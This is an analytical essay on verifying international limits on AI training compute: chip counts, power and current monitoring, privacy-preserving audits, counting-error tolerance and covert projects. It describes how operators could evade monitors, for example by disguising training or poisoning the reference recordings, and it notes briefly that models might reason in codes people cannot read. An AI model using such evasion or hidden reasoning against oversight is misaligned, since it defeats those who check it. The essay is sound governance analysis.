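Even if every serial number in the example were correct, inspectors would know only that the site had 102,000 H100e. That is enough to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty within hours. A recount the following week would not reveal the violation, because every chip would still be in place.

Power meters show whether the chips are busy. At Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per installed GB200, the site would draw about 84 megawatts when running normally, so a much lower reading would suggest idle chips. A high reading could mean the chips are training a model, serving customers or running a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Ansari considers power monitoring ready only for coarse checks like this one.

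H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform, so inspectors could measure utilisation directly instead of guessing it. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

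Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger exchanges needed to train one model across many groups. How well this works depends on the training limit. A group of 128 GB200 chips counts as 324 H100e and could reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in 72 days at 50% utilisation, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. Limiting link speeds would therefore suit a treaty with a high training limit better than it would suit MIRI's draft.

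Baker and colleagues would combine six kinds of evidence, each meant to be largely independent of the others:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, electrical power
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Inspectors would combine sensor readings with sample checks. They would re-run some of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides trusted, then check whether all the declared jobs added up to the computing that the sensors implied. A gap would suggest hidden work. Unlike the technical methods, whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

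### An experiment with one GPU

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could detect forbidden training from the electric current a chip draws. The experiment used one Nvidia H200 with a current probe clamped around its power supply. It assumed that the operator controls the chip's software but can't touch the probe.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current over 62 runs. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The forbidden activity was training, which was either done openly or disguised in one of five ways, such as mixing it with permitted work.

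Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described the pattern of the current in each window with 25 numbers that did not depend on its overall strength. An anomaly detector then learned the patterns of declared work, without any examples of training, and scored every window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work.

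Earlier studies instead used classifiers built from labelled examples of AI training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, also on one H200. By Kimpson's account, the classifier was 97% accurate on model families that weren't in its examples, but when training was disguised in one particular way, it detected only 48% to 88% of it until the researchers added a second test. Kimpson's detector flags anything that doesn't look like the declared work, so its designers don't need to anticipate each disguise.

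It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training, whichever disguise was used. On the day set aside for testing, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds, though in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and all used the same disguise.

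The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip generated text for only 28 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. That sample is so small that the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 110,000 a day at the example site. Inspectors would need a way to combine readings from many chips, and Kimpson didn't test one probe on several chips at once.

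An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone of training a model.

### Why the reference recording has to be honest

The method depends on recordings of declared work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. An operator could secretly train a model during the recording so that training would later look normal. When Kimpson added training windows equal to about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one type of disguised training. The monitor also raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspectors would have had no warning.

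An honest mistake can be just as damaging. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the detector learned from but kept it in those that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which inspectors would almost certainly notice.

Inspectors could test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle time, but not the one whose threshold recordings contained 5% training, because that monitor still detected ordinary training and missed only the disguised kind. The recordings should also cover several days. In a separate check, a reference made from a few minutes of one day's text generation flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. Nuclear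 inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a template, because they must first establish that the template is genuine.

Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models, and training a frontier model takes many chips working together. The imagined operator didn't adjust its disguises to beat the detector, and the experiment left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers. A company serving many models would also have to declare and record far more kinds of work. The result is good evidence that a chip's current can reveal hidden training under controlled conditions, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could monitor a real data centre this way.

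### Would totals be enough?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya argues that aggregate figures, such as the total operations used to train a model or the share of compute spent on training, reveal too little. Governments may want rules about which models companies can run, even internally, and what they can use them for. A site that spent 20% of its compute on training would report the same totals whether the other 80% ran an approved model for customers or a banned one for a cyberattack.

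Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model and links it to a particular chip and time. Inspectors could use the same records to check many rules, including ones the parties agreed to after installing the equipment.

There is still a good case for starting with totals. A cap on chips limits a total, so the parties need an accurate count to enforce it. MIRI's summary describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Totals also reveal less about a company's products, which should make them easier to negotiate. Detailed monitoring of declared sites would be of limited use if a large share of a country's chips were elsewhere.

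The number of chips is a better figure to start with than the share used for training, because inspectors can check the chip count by visiting sites, without evidence about individual computing jobs.

Cankaya's design might also suit parties that want to start with limited disclosure, because it separates what the equipment records from what inspectors learn. The parties could agree to release only totals at first and ask more detailed questions later without replacing the equipment.

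### Checking without seeing the secrets

A data centre may hold a company's model weights, its training code and its customers' conversations. An inspector who could read all of this data could easily verify what the chips were doing, but could also steal the data. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the owner wants to cheat and the inspector wants to spy. Even a register of chips is sensitive, because a rival could use it to choose which buildings to attack.

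Under the proposed solution, the owner would keep the data. Small devices on the network cables would record what passes between the machines and give inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the data later. Inspectors would choose some records at random, and the owner would load them into a computer cut off from outside networks. That computer would check the records against the codes, re-run the work and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

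Both sides would also have to trust the checking equipment. Cankaya proposes having simple devices from different suppliers repeat the same calculations, so that neither side has to rely on a chip made by the other. Cankaya aims to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. The design is a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it.

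A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let parties cheat safely. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Under this proposal, the owner would disclose more at each stage until the cause was clear.

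### Chips from several makers

A mixed fleet is harder to monitor as well as to count. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports behind Nvidia's location tool work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The earlier demonstration on H100s suggests older hardware could support something similar, but the tool doesn't cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend chips. Each maker would have to build comparable features, and the other side would have to trust them. The United States is unlikely to accept a location report that depends on Huawei's security, and China has as much reason to doubt Nvidia's.

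Monitoring devices outside the chip depend less on its maker. Koopmanschap and Barten think such devices might cover chips with no built-in security, but leave open whether this would work in every case. The devices would still need adapting to each chip design. Kimpson's detector was trained on recordings from the same chip it monitored, so inspectors would probably need new recordings for each type of chip and each kind of declared work. Three types of chip and ten kinds of work would require 30 sets of recordings, each spread over several days. There is some evidence that other methods can work across types of chip. Kimpson cites a classifier that reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but it used readings from Nvidia's software, which other makers' chips don't provide.

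When a site has a mix of chips, inspectors should report the share they can monitor both by number of chips and by H100e. If a site had 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 40,000 of Amazon's Trainium2, and inspectors could monitor only the GB200s, they would cover 50% of the chips but 79% of the computing power. The unmonitored Trainium2s would count as about 26,000 H100e, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. An owner who wanted to cheat would use those chips, so the parties would need to restrict them more tightly or switch them off until inspectors had a way to monitor them.

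## How much counting error can an agreement tolerate?

No count of AI chips will be exact, so the parties have to decide how much error they can accept, which depends on what they are trying to prevent. One way to set the limit is to assume that a cheater controls all the computing power the inspectors have missed and uses it for whatever the agreement forbids. If that amount could not do serious harm while the agreement lasted, the parties can accept the error.

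MIRI's draft treaty, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, tolerates almost no counting error. At 50% utilisation, 64 H100-equivalents (H100e) could finish a run of that size in a year. The world has roughly 20 million H100e, so inspectors would have to account for all but about three millionths of them. No count will be that precise, which helps explain why the draft also sets a threshold of 16 H100e for undeclared clusters and restricts research. If the ceiling were 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a secret run would need about 32,000 H100e to finish in a year. The tolerable error would then be 500 times larger, at 0.16% of the world's stock, but that would still be hard to achieve.

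### Missing chips, wrong ratios and wrong categories

Inspectors can overlook chips, convert chips to H100e at the wrong ratio, or accept a false account of what the chips are doing. Suppose an agreement lets a country own up to 1 million H100e and use 20% of them for AI research and development (R&D), and the country declares the full 1 million. The next table shows the effect of a 5% error of each kind.

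| Error | True total, H100e | Possible R&D compute, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Inspectors miss 50,000 H100e, all doing R&D | 1,050,000 | 250,000 |
| Every chip should count for 5% more | 1,050,000 | 210,000 |
| The country reports 50,000 H100e of R&D as customer service | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

Putting work in the wrong category doesn't affect a limit on total compute, but it weakens a limit on R&D as much as missing the chips would. Either error, on 5% of the fleet, adds 25% to the country's R&D compute, because the R&D allowance is a fifth of the fleet. With an allowance of 10%, the same error would add 50%. The audit error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen aim for would be magnified in the same way if it meant six percentage points of the fleet.

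A wrong ratio does less harm here because it raises R&D and everything else in proportion. It would matter more if the underrated chips did most of the research. The errors also compound. With all three at once, R&D compute would be:

(200,000 + 50,000 + 50,000) × 1.05 = 315,000 H100e

That is 57.5% over the limit, although no single error was larger than 5%.

Using the wrong category or conversion ratio is easier to correct than missing a chip, because an auditor can go back to the company's log. A missed chip has no log, so inspectors who find it later may never learn what it was used for.

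Counting error also limits which violations inspectors can prove. If their count is accurate to within 5%, an estimate of 1.03 million H100e doesn't show that a country has broken a limit of 1 million, so the country could stay 3% over for years. The parties could allow for this by setting the legal limit about 5% below the level they want to enforce, provided they agreed on the size of the error.

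### Errors that favour one side

Suppose two rivals each declare 1 million H100e but actually have 1.05 million. Neither has gained on the other, and if they discover the error, they can correct for it by lowering both limits to about 952,000. If only one of them has the extra 50,000, it has a 5% advantage, and lowering both limits makes that advantage larger. With limits of 500,000, the same 50,000 H100e would give the cheater a 10% advantage.

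Equal errors can still do harm. If the danger comes from the AI systems themselves, and not just from falling behind a rival, both countries are less safe when both exceed a safe level of compute. But nobody knows the safe level to within 5%, so a small overshoot on both sides matters much less than a suspicion that only one side is cheating.

Each of the largest errors mainly affects one country's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips into China by the end of 2025, and all of that uncertainty is in China's total. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 4.04 or 8.85 H100e depending on the definition, and that dispute would mainly affect the United States' total while export controls keep the chip out of China. These errors might partly cancel in a world total, but each government would still care about the error that put it at a disadvantage.

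Missing the same number of chips in both countries can still favour the one with fewer. China has roughly 2 million H100e on its territory, including smuggled chips, and the United States has perhaps 14 million. An uncounted 500,000 H100e in each country would add 25% to China's stock but less than 4% to the American stock, reducing the American lead from 7:1 to less than 6:1.

### How much could a secret project have under Plan A?

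The AI Futures Project published a supplement on covert projects with *AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Its figures are for a world with much more computing power than today's, about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. They come as a mixture of shares and amounts:

- The governments would trace about 98.5% of all chips and leave 1.5% unaccounted for, by the estimate Astral Codex Ten relays.
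- A competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States also carries out its part of the plan competently.
- The median estimate for such a project is 1.5 million H100e, before considering the chance that someone detects it.
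- In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100e.

Out of a total of 200 million H100e, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. It includes both the median of 1.5 million (0.75% of the total) and the 500,000 in the cheating branch (0.25%). The 1.5% that nobody can trace comes to 3 million H100e, slightly more than the top of the interval. That makes sense if some of the untraced chips are broken, lost or held by small owners unconnected to a secret project.

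The median looks a little high for the interval. The geometric midpoint of 0.1% and 1.4% is about 0.37%, or 750,000 H100e. The figures would match if the world's stock had doubled to 400 million H100e by the time of the deal, which would take about seven months at 3.3-fold annual growth. Alternatively, the distribution may be skewed towards larger projects.

The scenario's team expects a secret project to have about 30 times less compute than leading AI companies had before the deal, which is roughly consistent with the other figures. OpenAI had about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The same share of 200 million H100e would be about 23 million, and a thirtieth of that is about 770,000. A secret project with 1.5 million H100e would have about 15 times less compute than OpenAI's share, and one with 500,000 would have 46 times less.

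A project of the median size would be small by the standards of 2029, but it would have nearly as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. At 50% utilisation, it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about eight days.

The team estimates a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach a dangerous level of AI undetected before 2040, meaning AI that at least matches the top human experts at nearly everything. The figure is low mainly because compute drives AI research and a secret project would have very little of it. The estimate that a tenfold cut in R&D compute slows an intelligence explosion sixfold allows a rough check. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, a thirtyfold cut would slow it about 14-fold. An explosion that would have taken a leading company one year would then take the secret project about 14 years, until about 2043. If it would have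 taken the company only six months, the project could finish in 2036. So a 10% chance is plausible, but it depends heavily on how fast AI would have developed without the deal.

It also depends on nobody finding a radically better design. One reader of the scenario pointed out that, by some estimates, a human brain performs about a thousand trillion operations per second, which is close to the speed of one H100. If so, 1.5 million H100e could run the equivalent of 1.5 million brains, if anyone knew how. A member of the team replied that sudden advances using far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This suggests such an advance is unlikely in any given year, but the agreement would have to last more than ten years.

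### A smaller share of the same size

Suppose inspectors miss 1.5% of the world's AI compute, and the world's capacity then grows 3.3-fold in a year, its average rate since 2022. If the missed chips stay the same, their share falls:

1.5% ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.45%

After a second year it would be 0.14%. The agreement would appear to be getting tighter, but if the missed chips came to 3 million H100e at the start, they would still come to 3 million and could do just as much work.

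A secret project's share of total compute matters if the worry is that it will overpower everyone else, because companies operating legally with hundreds of times more compute would have better AI systems for research and defence. If the worry is that the project will build something dangerous at all, what matters is how much compute it has, since the amount needed doesn't increase when other people buy chips.

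A counting error that is tolerable under one kind of agreement can therefore be too large under another. In the online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project argued that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where many companies would legally run advanced AI, but might gain a great deal in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The commenter who favoured dismantling the industry was less worried, arguing that such a project would need years to turn better AI into weapons or factories, and that others would notice in a world without advanced computing or robots. The commenter also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find the project.

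Hidden chips also wear out. The same commenter thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If that is right, and the project couldn't replace them, most of a stock hidden in 2029 would have broken by 2034. That would stop a project that needed 14 years, but not one that needed three. A better estimate of how long the chips last could change the estimated risk as much as a better count.

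### Why a fixed limit gets looser

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed halves every year. After one year, a developer under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations could build a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ at the start. After five years, the same ceiling would allow a model that would have needed 32 × 10²⁴, and after ten years, about 1,000 × 10²⁴. Any chips the inspectors had missed would become more useful at the same rate, so a count that was accurate enough in the first year might not be in the fifth.

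An agreement could keep lowering its limits. At this rate of progress, a threshold of 16 H100e for undeclared clusters would have to fall to 8 after a year and to 1 after four. A single Nvidia B200 chip would then exceed it. Inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find, and owners who had obeyed the old rule would have to declare or give up equipment. A national limit of 1 million H100e would fall to 62,500 over the same four years. If a country had hidden 50,000 H100e at the start, its hidden compute would rise from 5% of the limit to 80%.

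The alternative is to slow research on algorithms, so that the limit doesn't have to fall so fast. MIRI's draft bans some kinds of research to do this. A commenter in the discussion with the AI Futures Project wanted to go further and restrict the publishing and teaching of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with security clearance would have access to advanced methods, and the United States and China would each keep officials in the other's laboratories at all times.

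Another participant objected that if the laboratories discovered a method that needed very little compute, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project added that restrictions on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe.

Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research, so that governments can anticipate dangerous methods and agree to ban them. Publication might also reduce the incentive to search for better algorithms, since no company could keep them to itself. But companies could still gain from being first, and in academic science the chance to publish is itself an incentive. A podcast host who took part in the discussion says that Dean, one of the scenario's contributors, accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come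 from regulation.

The commenter who favoured dismantling the chip industry doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. He or she imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI pleasanter to use. Academics suspect that the dataset also makes the model smarter. By the time a small American agency raises this with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter guessed that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and was more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

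The two answers overlap because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. One participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having large amounts of compute. If so, a tight limit on chips would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. The remaining 10% would matter most to a small secret project.

### When the counted chips are the danger

Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, concerns the chips that inspectors have counted correctly. He argues that the plan would hold back AI software from about 2030 while companies kept adding chips. Their total computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies could use all that computing power to improve AI.

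Davidson calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

- Collapse in 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, so a year's progress takes about two weeks
- Collapse in 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, so a year's progress takes less than a day

The second figure is hard to believe. One reader replied that some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips are available. The calculation also takes a relationship for one tenfold change in compute and applies it four times in a row. Still, the original objection doesn't depend on an explosion lasting less than a day. Even the two-week figure for 2033 is as short as one of the reporting periods Dean and Larsen propose for company disclosures, so a company could break the agreement and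 complete the explosion before its next report was due.

Banned methods would accumulate along with chips. Companies would have published these methods before governments banned them, and a government or company that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to try this would also grow. Each might fear that another would break the agreement first, which would give it a reason to act early.

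A larger legal stock is also harder to account for. If a stock of 200 million H100e grew 100-fold, to 20 billion, inspectors who could explain what 99.99% of it was doing would still leave 2 million H100e unexplained. That is more than the median estimate for a secret project in 2029. With a stock that large, a small error in classifying what known chips were doing could matter more than all the chips that went missing before the agreement.

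Plan A would deter violations by putting each country's data centres where the other could easily destroy them. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy that country's data centres.

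Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. The government would have to detect the violation and decide within days, and retaliation would do great harm to its own citizens, because the other side would destroy its data centres in return. China would have another reason to hesitate, because it would fall further behind the United States. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Each country keeps a reserve outside the other's reach, equal to the compute it had before the deal, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's. If both sides carried out their threats, only the reserves would be left, and China would go from about half of America's compute to a tenth.

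How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. But if the risk of extinction is only 10%, and limited compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, building up the chips could make things much worse.

### Algorithms leak and chips don't

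Davidson raised this objection with the AI Futures Project while commenting on a draft. The team's reason for adding chips anyway is that a secret project can use other people's algorithms but not their chips. The next table compares two ways of making legal AI projects 100 times more powerful, starting from 200 million H100e held legally and 1.5 million in a secret project. In the table, an H100e with algorithms 100 times more efficient counts as 100 H100e.

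| | Legal projects | Secret project | Legal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 million | 1.5 million | 133 to 1 |
| 100 times more chips | 20 billion | 1.5 million | 13,300 to 1 |
| 100 times better algorithms, all leaked | 20 billion | 150 million | 133 to 1 |
| 100 times better algorithms, a tenfold gain leaked | 20 billion | 15 million | 1,330 to 1 |

Giving the legal projects more chips doesn't strengthen the secret project, but leaked algorithmic improvements make it up to 100 times more powerful, even though the legal projects keep their lead. If the danger is a secret project reaching a certain level of capability, however far ahead the legal projects are, the team's choice is clearly safer.

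Davidson grants that software is likely to leak while hardware is not, but thinks the parties could reduce the leakage by improving security, favouring algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute, and designing legal chips and software together so that the software runs badly on anything else. These measures would move the result towards the last row of the table or better. The parties would have to maintain them for years, whereas a chip that a secret project never obtained needs no further protection.

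Safety is another argument for adding chips. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but to get the same ability from fewer chips, they might turn to models that reason in internal codes people can't read. Davidson thinks this is a serious drawback of relying on software, although researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe.

Davidson would nevertheless begin by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because that choice is easier to reverse. If the models became too hard to understand, the parties could add chips later. If they added chips first and then found that they couldn't verify how people used them, they would have to destroy extremely expensive data centres and factories. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall and suspects that the AI Futures Project is also unsure. Larsen,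 the scenario's first-listed contributor, has asked for a full scenario built around limiting compute.

The team's own estimates lend some support to Davidson's concern. The team puts the chance that a secret project reaches the dangerous level undetected before 2040 at 10%, and the chance that the deal collapses or becomes much weaker in that time at about 50%. A weakened deal need not lead to a race, and the damage from the two failures could differ greatly. But if collapse or serious weakening is five times as likely as a successful secret project, it makes little sense to accept a much larger stock of legal chips just so that the uncounted ones matter less.
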